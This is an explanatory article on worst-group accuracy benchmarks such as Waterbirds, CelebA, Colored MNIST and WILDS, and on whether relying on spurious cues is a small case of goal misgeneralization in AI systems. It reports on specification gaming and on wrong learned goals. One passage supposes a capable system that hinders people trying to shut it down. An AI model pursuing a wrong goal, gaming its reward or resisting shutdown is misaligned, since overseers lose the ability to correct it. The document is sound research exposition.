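# Worst-Group Accuracy Benchmarks and the Detection of Wrong-Goal Pursuit

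## What the benchmarks test and what pursuing a wrong goal means

A worst-group accuracy benchmark is a set of examples for testing machine-learning models, in which a misleading cue usually matches the right answer but sometimes doesn't. Researchers built the best-known ones between 2019 and 2021 to find out whether a model had learned the task or only the cue. In the same years, AI safety researchers were writing about a failure that sounds similar, in which a capable system learns the wrong goal in training and pursues it competently once circumstances change. Researchers disagree about whether the benchmarks measure a small version of that failure.

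### The gull on the grass

Suppose an engineer trains a program on several thousand photographs to sort birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Most of the waterbirds in the photographs are on or above water, and most of the landbirds are among plants. The trained program does well on similar new photographs, but it classifies a gull standing on grass as a landbird.

A classifier is a program like this one, which assigns each input to one of a few classes. The correct class for a photograph is its label. The core feature is the part of the input that the engineer wants the answer to depend on, which here is the bird. The background predicts the label well in the training photographs but is not part of the task, and the link between the two breaks when someone photographs a gull in a park. Such a link is called a spurious correlation. A classifier that relies on the background is using it as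 a proxy, meaning that it follows one feature in place of another because the two agreed in training. The bird example comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. Their version uses forest instead of grass.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the model to minimize its average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number for how wrong the model is on one example. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training photographs show a bird against its usual background. A rule that uses only the background gets those 950 right, and the other 50 have little effect on the average loss. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, large neural networks fit the unusual training photographs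 too, but still made many mistakes on new photographs of the same kind.

An ordinary test would miss the fault too, because test photographs from the same source carry the same cue, and the background-only rule would score 95%. To expose the fault, researchers divide the test examples into groups, each made up of all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. The bird task has four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. The background-only rule is always right about waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and always wrong about the other two groups. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, so for this rule it is zero. Real networks seldom depend on the background so completely, but the gap between average and worst-group accuracy can be wide. One of the ordinarily trained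 networks in the Waterbirds experiments reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

Besides helping with diagnosis, worst-group accuracy gives a lower bound on a model's accuracy when the proportions of the groups change. Such a change is called a subpopulation shift. It is a common kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A subpopulation shift would occur if the engineer's customers mostly photographed gulls in parks. Accuracy on the new data is then a weighted average of the accuracies on the separate groups, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. The bound holds for every possible mix of the groups, as long as the photographs within each group stay the same in kind. It does not hold for a group that nobody has listed. It also does not cover cases such as a hospital that contributed nothing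 to the training data, which *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) treats separately as domain generalization.

Other benchmarks use the same design. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the model must identify hair color, and the misleading cue is gender. In Colored MNIST, the cue is the color of handwritten digits. In a language task, the model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the cues are words like "never" and "nobody", which appear unusually often in the contradictory sentences that crowd workers wrote. *WILDS* is a collection of ten datasets from practical applications. Its groups are sometimes regions of the world or demographic identities, and they do not always involve a planted cue.

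### Two ways to fail somewhere new

The programs discussed so far give an answer and stop. The idea of pursuing a wrong goal comes mainly from research on agents, which are programs that take a series of actions in some environment. Researchers usually train agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a numerical reward.

In 2019 Evan Hubinger, Vladimir Mikulik and three co-authors published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, about the possibility that training produces a model that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, and that this objective differs from the one its trainers used. Mikulik wrote up a leftover idea from that project in a short note, *2-D Robustness*. He pointed out that when conditions change, a system can lose performance either because it breaks or because it keeps working well towards something other than what its trainers wanted.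 The note therefore replaces the usual single measure of robustness, the share of its performance that a system keeps, with two axes, which Mikulik labeled, with some hesitation, "capabilities" and "alignment".

With the second axis, more robustness is no longer always better, as it is on a single scale. A system that keeps its abilities in a new setting but not its objective may be worse than one that becomes confused, because it can use those abilities to pursue the wrong objective. Mikulik's example was a system competent enough to hinder people trying to shut it down.

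The standard example is much more harmless. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game of running and jumping, on levels where the coin that earned the reward was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin too and continued to the end of the level.

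Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Older texts call it objective misgeneralization or an objective robustness failure. In capability misgeneralization, by contrast, the abilities break down and the system does nothing coherent. A CoinRun agent that died at the first unfamiliar obstacle would be an example, and it would have collected the same reward as one that ran past the coin.

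The distinction between blundering and pursuing a wrong goal matters even when both earn the same reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why with the example of an agent that plans. Such an agent has one internal model of how the world responds to its actions and another of which outcomes are good. Improving the first model will probably make the agent blunder less. But if the second is systematically wrong, the same improvement makes the agent better at bringing about the wrong outcomes, so an intervention that normally helps a system generalize could do harm.

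Goal misgeneralization is also distinct from a badly chosen reward. In CoinRun the reward was right, because the agent earned points only for the coin. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) contrasts goal misgeneralization with specification gaming, where a system exploits a flaw in what its designers chose to reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats the two as different ways a model can end up with goals its developers did not intend, and it too uses the coin agent as an example.

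Mikulik conceded that the two-axis picture lacked a way to measure either axis. On the single scale, one can subtract the score in the new conditions from the score in the old ones, but there was no comparable method for measuring abilities and alignment separately. A reader of the note suggested inferring from a system's behavior which reward it seems to be pursuing, training a fresh system until it does equally well by that reward, and counting the training steps. The difficulty, raised in another discussion under the note, is that one can always redescribe a clumsy pursuit of one goal as a perfect pursuit of some odder goal. Behavior alone therefore cannot settle whether a system is incompetent or has a different aim, although people with further information about the system can often make a sensible guess. Langosco and colleagues later proposed a formal criterion, but they acknowledge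 that it quickly becomes intractable to calculate in large environments.

Early in those comments, one commenter asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure. Another offered an image classifier fooled by an altered picture, and argued that the classifier had no optimizer inside it, so the failure could only be one of capability. The questioner was not satisfied and asked why misclassifying a panda would not count as an objective failure if the objective is to classify pandas accurately.

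### How the two lines of research met

Safety researchers had the concept of a wrong learned goal for some years before they had much to test it with. As late as 2022, Langosco and colleagues could present their game-playing agents as the first empirical demonstrations. Mainstream machine learning already had datasets built to set a proxy against the intended feature, and an agreed way to score the results. But the people who built those datasets wrote about accuracy on rare cases and fairness between demographic groups, and rarely about goals.

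The two still had personal and financial links. Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, is the last author of the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds. The same paper studied group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a model to minimize the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Liang had earlier held a grant for AI safety research from a Future of Life Institute program. *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the proposal, which promised models suited to any test conditions within a "safe" family, whereas existing methods aimed at one fixed set of conditions. Group DRO fits that description, with the possible mixtures of the known groups as the family. Kumar also quotes Liang's remark that average accuracy "is not a good interface for AI safety", though Liang was arguing for systems that can report that they do not know an answer.

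Open Philanthropy then recommended a larger grant of $1,337,600 over four years for work by Liang and three graduate students on AI safety and alignment, according to its *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017). Liang expected the work to clarify how existing research on reliable machine learning bears on the risks of advanced AI. The planned topics listed included resistance to adversarial attacks and models that can detect their own uncertainty, but not spurious correlations. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge "an Open Philanthropy Project Award" without specifying which one. Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the CoinRun experiments. A shared funder is weak evidence that two research programs have the same subject, but it makes it less surprising that people began to compare them.

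By mid-2022, alignment researchers were building their own image benchmarks. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* announced HappyFaces, a dataset from Aligned AI. Its labeled pictures show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". Because the labels fit both the expression and the word, the challenge is to produce a classifier for each, using unlabeled pictures in which the two sometimes conflict. A commenter soon pointed out that Waterbirds was a related dataset, differing mainly in that its cue is strong but imperfect, whereas face and word always agree in the labeled part of HappyFaces.

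The two fields have continued to exchange ideas. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which concerns agents, relies on the assumption, familiar from work on spurious correlations, that the trainer has a reliable signal in favor of the true goal when it conflicts with the proxy. Tests of agents are also no longer scarce. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and still uses the definition of goal misgeneralization from the 2022 papers.

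Langosco and colleagues noted the resemblance themselves, writing that in both cases a model relies on something that predicts success in training but not elsewhere. They added that failures of ability and failures of goal are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, where classifiers are trained on labeled examples. This difficulty is central to the dispute over whether a classifier that calls the gull a landbird has done, on a small scale, what the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin.

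One position is that a classifier that relies on a spurious correlation has learned a wrong goal. An appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) takes this view of image classification, where a network intended to detect wolves may have acquired the goal of detecting snow. A second position is that a classifier has no goal to get wrong because it takes no series of actions towards an outcome, so its error is a different phenomenon even if the cause in the training data is much the same. A third is that worst-group accuracy alone cannot settle the question, because it can be low both when a network that classifies birds has learned to rely on the background and when it has learned something about birds but too little to recognize the rare cases.

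## How Waterbirds, CelebA, Colored MNIST and WILDS are built and scored

Proponents of all three positions cite scores from the same few datasets, which differ in ways that affect what a low score can mean. Researchers added the misleading cue to Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, so they know exactly how strong it is. In CelebA and in CivilComments, a WILDS task about online comments, the cue was already in the data. Several other WILDS tasks have a worst group but no single known cue.

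### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a set of photographs labeled with each bird's species and pixel-level outline. They classed seabirds (such as albatrosses, puffins and gulls) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, which makes this the smallest of the four groups.

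In the test set and the validation set, which researchers use to tune a method's settings, waterbirds and landbirds are each split evenly between water and land backgrounds. If the test set had the same skew as the training set, it would have too few images of the rare groups to measure accuracy on them reliably.

The balanced validation set also makes tuning easier than it would be in practice. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 1,199 images. If waterbirds make up 23% of it, as they do in the training set, about 140 of those images show a waterbird on land, more than twice as many as in the training set. Most real projects would hold out part of their skewed training data for validation, and Sagawa and colleagues expected that to make tuning harder and noisier.

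To score a model, let Acc(g) be the share of the test examples in group g that it classifies correctly. Then:

Worst-group accuracy = the minimum of Acc(g) over all groups g

Average accuracy = the sum over all groups of p(g) × Acc(g)

Here p(g) is the group's share of the training set. If the test set has the same mix of groups as the training set, the second formula gives ordinary accuracy. The Waterbirds test set has a different mix, so weighting by p(g) restores the training proportions, and the average estimates the model's accuracy on new images like those it was trained on.

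The four group counts show how far apart the two numbers can be for the background-only rule. The last column gives that rule's accuracy in each group.

| Group | Training images | Share p(g) | Background-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

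This rule has an average accuracy of 73.0% + 22.0% = 95.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Without the weights, its average on the balanced test set would be 50%, because half the birds of each kind are on the unusual background.

The ordinarily trained network's average accuracy of 97.3% is only 2.3 points higher than that of a classifier that uses only the background. Its worst-group accuracy of 60.0% is 60 points higher, so it must be using the bird a good deal. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, the network's 40% error rate there lowered average accuracy by less than half a point (40% of 1.2%).

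### CelebA

CelebA's portraits already came with annotations for attributes such as blond hair, eyeglasses and smiling, so no images had to be cut and pasted together. Sagawa and colleagues used the annotations for blond hair and "male". The 162,770 training portraits include 71,629 of non-blond women, 66,874 of non-blond men, 22,880 of blond women and 1,387 of blond men.

Gender in CelebA is a different kind of cue from background in Waterbirds, where each background points to one kind of bird. About 98% of the men in CelebA are not blond, but 76% of the women are not blond either. The most accurate rule based on gender alone is therefore to answer "not blond" for everybody, which would score 85.1% on average and 0% for both blond women and blond men. A network that does well on blond women and badly on blond men must be combining gender with hair rather than using gender in its place, for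 instance by requiring stronger evidence of blond hair for men. "The network uses the proxy" therefore describes such a network less precisely than it would describe a hypothetical classifier that sees only backgrounds.

Extra portraits of blond men could not be made for the CelebA test set, so it keeps its natural proportions, and the worst-group score is based on few portraits. Sagawa and colleagues report 88.9% worst-group accuracy for their best method, with a sampling error of 2.3 percentage points, which implies that the group has fewer than 200 test portraits. A difference of two or three points between good methods on CelebA may therefore be due to chance.

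The language task with the contradictory sentences uses the MultiNLI dataset, and its cue, a negation word, also came with the data. Each pair of sentences is labeled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. These three labels, each with and without a negation word, make six groups. The smallest, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, contains sentences that have a negation word but still follow from their partner.

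### Colored MNIST

Martin Arjovsky and three co-authors built Colored MNIST for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) from MNIST, a standard set of grayscale handwritten digits. They labeled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped each label with a probability of 25%, so some images of a 3, for example, have the label 1. They then colored the images based on the resulting labels, red for 1 and green for 0, but gave each image some chance of getting the opposite color. This chance was 20% in one training set and 10% in another. It was 90% in the test set, which reverses the link between color and label.

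Color predicts the label better than shape does because the color is based on the label after the switching. Shape matches the final label in 75% of images, whereas color matches it in 80% of one training set and 90% of the other. If the two sets are equally large, color matches the final label in 85% of the training images. Out of 1,000 such images, color and shape both match it in about 638, only color does in 212, only shape does in 113, and neither does in 37. When the two disagree, a classifier is therefore right more often if it follows color.

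Unlike Waterbirds, Colored MNIST has a proxy that gives higher training accuracy than the intended feature. A network that read digits perfectly would get 75% on the Colored MNIST training images, less than a network that ignored the digits and used the color, so ordinary training favors the proxy. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label and the background matches it only 95% of the time, so a network that recognized waterbirds perfectly would get the best possible training accuracy, apart from any mislabeled images. Colored MNIST is also a poor parallel to CoinRun, where the intended goal earned just as much reward in training as the proxy. It is closer to a badly chosen reward, at least judging by the average loss on the pooled training images.

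The training data still contain the information needed to find the intended feature, because color is more reliable in one training set than in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. There are two training sets because the method that *Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across training sets.

The original Colored MNIST score is accuracy on the whole test set, where the link between color and label is reversed, and does not involve groups. A classifier that used only color would get 10%, and one that used only shape would get 75%. Ordinary training produced 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. This leaves open how well the network can still use the digits' shapes. The proposed method got 70.8% on the training sets and 66.9% on the test set. An ordinarily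 trained network that saw the images in gray got 73.5% and 73.0%, close to the 75% limit set by label noise.

Later papers kept the dataset's name but changed the score. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the images into four groups by label and color and reports accuracy on the worst group. Ordinary training gets 3.4% in that group and 12.9% on average. Garg and colleagues use a version with five colors and five classes, each a pair of digits. Color matches class for 99.5% of the training images and is unrelated to it in the test set. Of the 25 groups, the 20 with a mismatched color have about 13 training images each. Ordinary training gets 0.0% in the worst group and 20.1% on average, almost exactly what a classifier that uses only color would get with five equally common colors. Other methods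 average about 90% on this version, which would be impossible with the original's label noise. The figures 17.1%, 3.4% and 0.0% all come from ordinary training on "Colored MNIST", but they are not comparable.

### CivilComments

In CivilComments, the WILDS task closest to Waterbirds in purpose, an example need not belong to exactly one group, as it must in the other benchmark designs. The task is to detect toxic comments automatically. Earlier research had found that classifiers tend to flag harmless comments because they mention certain groups of people. The dataset has about 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowd workers judged whether each comment was toxic, and crowd workers also noted which of eight identities it mentioned: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Both labels were set by majority vote. The identity labels do not depend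 on who wrote the comment.

Each of the eight identities gives two groups, the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention it, for a total of 16. Koh and colleagues separated the two because a model can make equally many mistakes about two identities and still be biased, if it flags harmless comments about one and overlooks toxic comments about the other. The groups overlap, since a comment can mention both women and Muslims, and comments that mention no identity belong to none of them. The worst of the 16 accuracies is therefore a lower bound on accuracy for any mixture of these groups, but not for online comments in general or for comments that mention a particular combination of identities. Many such combinations are too rare in the data for a good estimate.

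Ordinary training reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% in the worst group. Much of this gap arose because the model was less accurate on toxic comments in general, whichever identities they mentioned. Toxic comments are a minority of the training data. When Koh and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, without using identity labels, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%.

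The differences that remained after this kind of balancing look more like the result of a spurious correlation. When the two labels were balanced in training, models correctly classified 92.6% of the harmless comments that mention Christians as harmless, but only 72.2% of those that mention Black people and 73.4% of those that mention White people. Koh and colleagues point out that label errors could also cause these differences, because annotators may disagree more often about comments that mention some identities. One could check by training a separate model on each group, but the groups are too small. Comments that mention Black people, for example, make up less than 4% of the training data.

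### Regions, villages and reviewers

Four WILDS tasks combine a subpopulation shift with a move to something absent from training, such as a later period or a new country. They are FMoW, PovertyMap, Amazon and Py150, which involves completing computer code. Each has its own worst-case score.

In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), the model classifies satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 and later. The groups are five regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. They are not divided further by label, and the score is the accuracy in the worst region. With ordinary training, that region was Africa, at 32.3%, while the average over all test images was 53.0%.

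A shortage of African training images does not fully explain the result, because the model reached 59.1% on Oceania, which also has few. African images are not inherently harder either, since the same model got 69.1% on African test images from the training years, more than in Asia, Europe or the Americas. The collapse appears only when region and period change together. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more over these years and may be less similar than Oceania to the regions with plentiful data. When they trained a model on the same number of images but took half from the later years, its worst-region accuracy was 48.6%, so the change of period accounts for a good part of the loss. But nobody has identified a feature in FMoW that corresponds to the background in Waterbirds, so a low score on FMoW is much weaker evidence of a learned proxy than a low score on Waterbirds.

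In PovertyMap, the model uses a satellite image to estimate an index of household wealth for one of 19,669 villages in 23 African countries. The countries in the test set do not appear in training. Because the index is continuous, Koh and colleagues replace accuracy with the correlation between the estimates and survey results, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. They calculate it separately for urban and rural places and take the lower value. Ordinary training gave a correlation of 0.78 over all places, but the lower value was 0.45.

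The overall correlation can be higher than both the urban and rural correlations because urban areas are generally wealthier. A model gets much of its overall correlation just by telling urban areas from rural ones, and the stricter measure removes that advantage. Being urban therefore acts as a proxy for wealth, although it is also a genuine sign of it. Other signs may not carry over between countries. Earlier research used metal and thatched roofs to tell richer from poorer households in Kenya and Uganda, but a metal roof could be a sign of poverty in another country.

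In the Amazon task, each group is one reviewer. The model reads a product review and predicts its rating, from one to five stars. The test set has 75 reviews from each of 1,334 reviewers who are not in the training data. Accuracy for single reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. With so many small groups, the minimum would depend on one unusual person, so Koh and colleagues report the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. The model does better for about nine reviewers in ten. Ordinary training got 53.8% on this measure and 71.9% on average.

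Chance explains part of that difference. If the model were equally accurate for every reviewer, random variation in samples of 75 reviews would still put the 10th percentile at 65.4%, which accounts for 6.5 of the 18.1 points between the two scores. The rest could come from particular reviewers' habits that mislead the model, but also from reviewers whose text gives little indication of the stars they chose.

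Koh and colleagues selected datasets for WILDS in which a realistic shift made ordinarily trained models perform much worse. They left out datasets in which the shift made little difference, including ones on police stops, driving scenes and Yelp reviews. Results on WILDS are therefore evidence that shifts in realistic data can cause such losses, but they can't be used to estimate how common the losses are.

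### Scores from 2019 to 2026

The next table gives the original results of ordinary training, which are now mainly of historical interest. The first three rows are from Sagawa and colleagues, the fourth from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, and the rest from Koh and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Worst-case measure | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst of 4 groups | 97.3% | 60.0% |
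| CelebA | Worst of 4 groups | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Worst of 6 groups | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Colored MNIST | Accuracy with colors reversed | 87.4% (training sets) | 17.1% |
| CivilComments | Worst of 16 overlapping groups | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| FMoW | Worst of 5 regions | 53.0% | 32.3% |
| PovertyMap | Lower of urban and rural correlation | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% |

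These baselines depend on the details of training. For Waterbirds, recent papers report worst-group accuracies from 62.6% to 73.2% for ordinarily trained networks.

Most of the improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA came early. The paper that introduced Waterbirds already reported worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA for carefully tuned group DRO. In 2026, Jo and colleagues reported 90.9% and 90.4% for their method, POTER. The main change since then is that methods can work with fewer group labels. Group DRO needs one for every training image, while POTER needs them only for the validation images and gives more weight to training images that resemble the rare groups among them.

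Some methods now use no group labels. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) sorts the training images into clusters by appearance, generates artificial images to fill out the sparse clusters, and retrains on the result. It reports worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA. The best competitor without group labels in its Waterbirds comparison reaches 88.7%. However, Garg and colleagues list an older method, ExMap, at 92.5% and also class it as using no group labels, so it is unclear which of these methods performs best.

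Higher worst-group scores usually come with somewhat lower averages. In the comparison by Jo and colleagues, average accuracy on Waterbirds is 97.3% with ordinary training and 92.7% with POTER. On CelebA, the figures are 94.9% and 91.2%. A classifier that stops using a cue that is right 95% of the time will probably lose some accuracy on images where the cue would have helped. On Waterbirds, POTER narrows the gap between average and worst-group accuracy from almost 35 percentage points to less than 2.

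The room for improvement differs by dataset. On the four-group version of Colored MNIST, POTER gets 72.5% in the worst group, and a classifier that reads every digit correctly would get about 75%, so little is left to gain. Waterbirds may also have a ceiling below 100%, because some of its birds are mislabeled, as Jo and colleagues note. CivilComments has more room. Among the methods Jo and colleagues compare, the best worst-group accuracy is 72.9%, up from 58.6% for ordinary training, while average accuracy is around 90%.

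These comparisons are limited in two ways. Garg and colleagues still use ResNet-50, the image network that Sagawa and colleagues used in 2019, for Waterbirds and CelebA. Keeping the network fixed is sensible for comparing training methods, but it doesn't show how the strongest current models would score. The three 2026 papers also leave out FMoW, PovertyMap and Amazon, and test their methods on datasets whose cue somebody has already named.

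## The case that relying on a proxy is a small version of pursuing a wrong goal

A worst-group score measures errors, and whether those errors amount to pursuing a wrong goal depends on what it takes for a system to have a goal. Researchers who regard the benchmarks as small tests of goal misgeneralization usually treat a goal as a description of what a system does competently, and they do not require anything inside the system to correspond to that description.

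### A definition without an inner goal

The fullest statement of this view is in *Goal Misgeneralization*. The paper starts from the usual description of a machine learning system as a function that turns inputs into outputs. A classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, while an agent takes what it has observed so far and returns its next action. Training adjusts the function's parameters, which are numbers, in search of a setting that scores well on the training data.

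Trouble can arise when two settings of a network's parameters score about equally well in training but behave differently in some later situation. Since the training score doesn't favor either setting, which one training produces depends on what the network learns most easily and on chance, including its random starting values.

A failure of this kind counts as goal misgeneralization if the system is still capable of the intended task in the new situation but its behavior there is consistent with a different goal. Here, a system is capable of a task if someone could tune it to do the task well in little time compared with training a new system from scratch. The tuning might be a little extra training or, for a language model, a better prompt. Behavior is consistent with a goal if one can view the system, without any tuning, as performing some task well. Neither condition requires planning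 or an internal representation of the goal.

The conditions do exclude some failures. In the paper's example, the experimenters flipped an agent's observations during the test. The agent did nothing coherent, so it had failed to generalize, but it was not performing some other task well. Goal misgeneralization is therefore only one kind of robustness failure.

However, the definition also applies outside reinforcement learning. In one of the paper's examples, researchers showed the language model Gopher a few dialogues in which it asked for the values of unknown letters before working out an arithmetic expression. When they gave it expressions with no unknowns, it often asked a redundant question. Gopher had only examples to imitate and had received no reward for asking questions.

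An appendix to the paper extends the idea to image classification and describes spurious correlations as a problem that "can be viewed as" goal misgeneralization. It includes a table of well-known cases. A network meant to detect tumors may have learned to detect rulers, which tend to appear in photographs of growths that a doctor already found suspicious. A network meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays may have learned to tell which hospital an X-ray came from, which helps if pneumonia is more common among one hospital's patients. The third case is the wolf detector that learned to detect snow. "Can be viewed as" is a modest claim, meaning that the description fits but that another might fit equally well.

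In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) also include a classifier among their examples of systems that follow proxy goals. In an old and possibly apocryphal story, a network that was supposed to find tanks in photographs learned to recognize the weather instead. They list it with a self-driving car that hit a jaywalking pedestrian and a chatbot so helpful that it explained how to hotwire a car. They argue that in all three cases the training data do not contain enough detail to settle which goal the designers had in mind, and the system learns the simplest goal that fits the data.

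They then give a formal definition, based on the one by Langosco and colleagues. Let R be the intended reward and R′ some other reward. Let π be the trained system's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let π(R) and π(R′) be policies that maximize each reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs if there is an R′ such that:

In the training environments: π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)

In the new environments: π ≈ π(R′), but π(R′) differs from π(R)

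In CoinRun, R is 1 for getting the coin and R′ is 1 for reaching the right-hand end. The same two rewards can be defined for a classifier if one treats it as an agent whose only action is its answer. In the bird task, R would be 1 when the answer matches the bird and R′ would be 1 when it matches the background. Armstrong and colleagues do not treat classifiers this way, since they define goal misgeneralization as a failure in reinforcement learning, but their tank example makes little sense otherwise.

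### Waterbirds, clause by clause

Waterbirds is not in the appendix's table, so what follows is an application of the definition and not a result from *Goal Misgeneralization*.

The definition first requires two parameter settings that score about equally well in training. Networks large enough to memorize the exceptions to a rule meet this requirement. A rule that used only the background would get 240 of the 4,795 training images wrong, so it would score somewhat lower than a network that recognized every bird. However, the large networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained also fit the unusual training images. A network can combine the background rule with memorized answers for the 240 exceptions, and it then matches the bird-recognizing network in training but not on new photographs of waterbirds on land.

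The comparison with pursuing a wrong goal fits HappyFaces more cleanly, because the face and the word agree in every labeled picture and there are no exceptions to memorize. It fits the original Colored MNIST less well, because color predicts the training labels better than shape does.

The capability clause is harder to judge. Testing it would mean briefly fine-tuning the failing network on a small set of photographs in which the background no longer predicts the bird, then comparing it with a network trained from scratch on the same photographs. Researchers have done something close to this with last-layer retraining, which refits only the network's final linear layer, but the clause remains open until their results are weighed.

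The remaining requirement is that the network's behavior be consistent with another goal. A classifier that used only the background would meet it easily, since it would sort scenes into land and water without error in all four groups. But the real network has 60.0% accuracy in its worst group, where the answer that fits the background is always wrong. Only 40% of its answers there fit the background, so even in that group it classifies birds more accurately than scenes.

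One could instead say the model has a mixed goal, such as to follow the bird when it is clear and the background otherwise, and this may well be accurate. But if such mixtures count as goals, nearly any pattern of errors is consistent with one. Readers of Mikulik's note raised the same difficulty when they objected that a clumsy system can be redescribed as one that perfectly pursues an odd goal.

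Agents' scores also need careful interpretation. When Armstrong and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained CoinRun agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, it got the coin in 59.13% of them, which looks similar to the 60.0% on Waterbirds. But a program that just kept moving right, with random jumps, got the coin in 55.50% of levels, because the coin was often in its path. Armstrong and colleagues also saw the trained agent keep jumping against the right-hand wall in one level, with the coin in view behind it.

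A model that followed only the proxy would score 55.50% in CoinRun and 0% in the worst group of Waterbirds. The two similar scores of about 60% therefore suggest that the CoinRun agent hardly pursues the coin, while the Waterbirds model makes considerable use of the bird.

Some benchmark results resemble the CoinRun result. On Garg and colleagues' five-color version of Colored MNIST, which lacks the original's label noise, the ordinarily trained network scored almost exactly as a competent color classifier would. If the capability clause also holds, this network satisfies the definition about as well as the CoinRun agent does. The case for a small version of goal misgeneralization is therefore stronger for some networks and datasets than for others, and it is not strongest for Waterbirds, the best-known example.

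### Mistaking a correlate for a cause

Another argument for the view concerns how the failures arise and centers on causal confusion, a term from research on imitation learning. A system is causally confused when it has learned a wrong model of what causes what.

Suppose that sunny weather makes people wear shorts and buy ice cream, and that a program has data on clothes and purchases but not on the weather. It will learn that shorts predict ice cream sales. If it only forecasts sales, the worst that can happen is a bad forecast. But if a shop uses it to decide how to sell more ice cream, it might recommend handing out free shorts and organize the handout very efficiently. The same confusion that could cause a bad forecast would then lead to competent work towards something useless. On this argument, a classifier that relies on a spurious correlation is a wrong-goal agent that has not yet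 been used to make decisions.

More data of the same kind would not help. Suppose people in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% of the time when it is not. If it is sunny on 80% of the occasions when people wear shorts, they buy ice cream 77% of the time overall. In a cloudier place, where it is sunny on only 20% of those occasions, they buy it 38% of the time. A larger sample from the sunny place would only make the program's estimate of 77% more precise. The link between color and label in Colored MNIST likewise varies between the two training sets.

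Researchers in robotics use the same causal account for systems that act. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) considers a robot that picks up objects. Let u stand for the shape and position of the object, v for a background texture that always accompanied it in training, and a for the robot's action. The ideal policy satisfies:

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

The equation means that once the robot has taken the object into account, the background does not affect what it does. If a instead stands for a label, u for the bird and v for the scene, the same equation describes the ideal classifier for Waterbirds. According to the paper, a robot can come to depend on the background if the background is easier to learn, even when the object is the better guide. In Waterbirds, too, the bird is a more reliable cue than the scene.

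In 2026 the researchers who proposed tie training, a way of making language models rely less on misleading features, wrote that goal misgeneralization, shortcut learning and spurious correlations are different labels for one sort of problem. They studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses where someone has marked the better one. In their simplified picture, the model scores each possible action by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results, then chooses the action with the highest score. Some features, such as honesty, determine how good the action is. Others, such as length or the appearance of success, only tend to accompany good actions in training. The model has a wrong goal to the extent that it puts weight on the second kind. The researchers proved that, under these assumptions, preference training leaves some weight on those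 features even with unlimited data.

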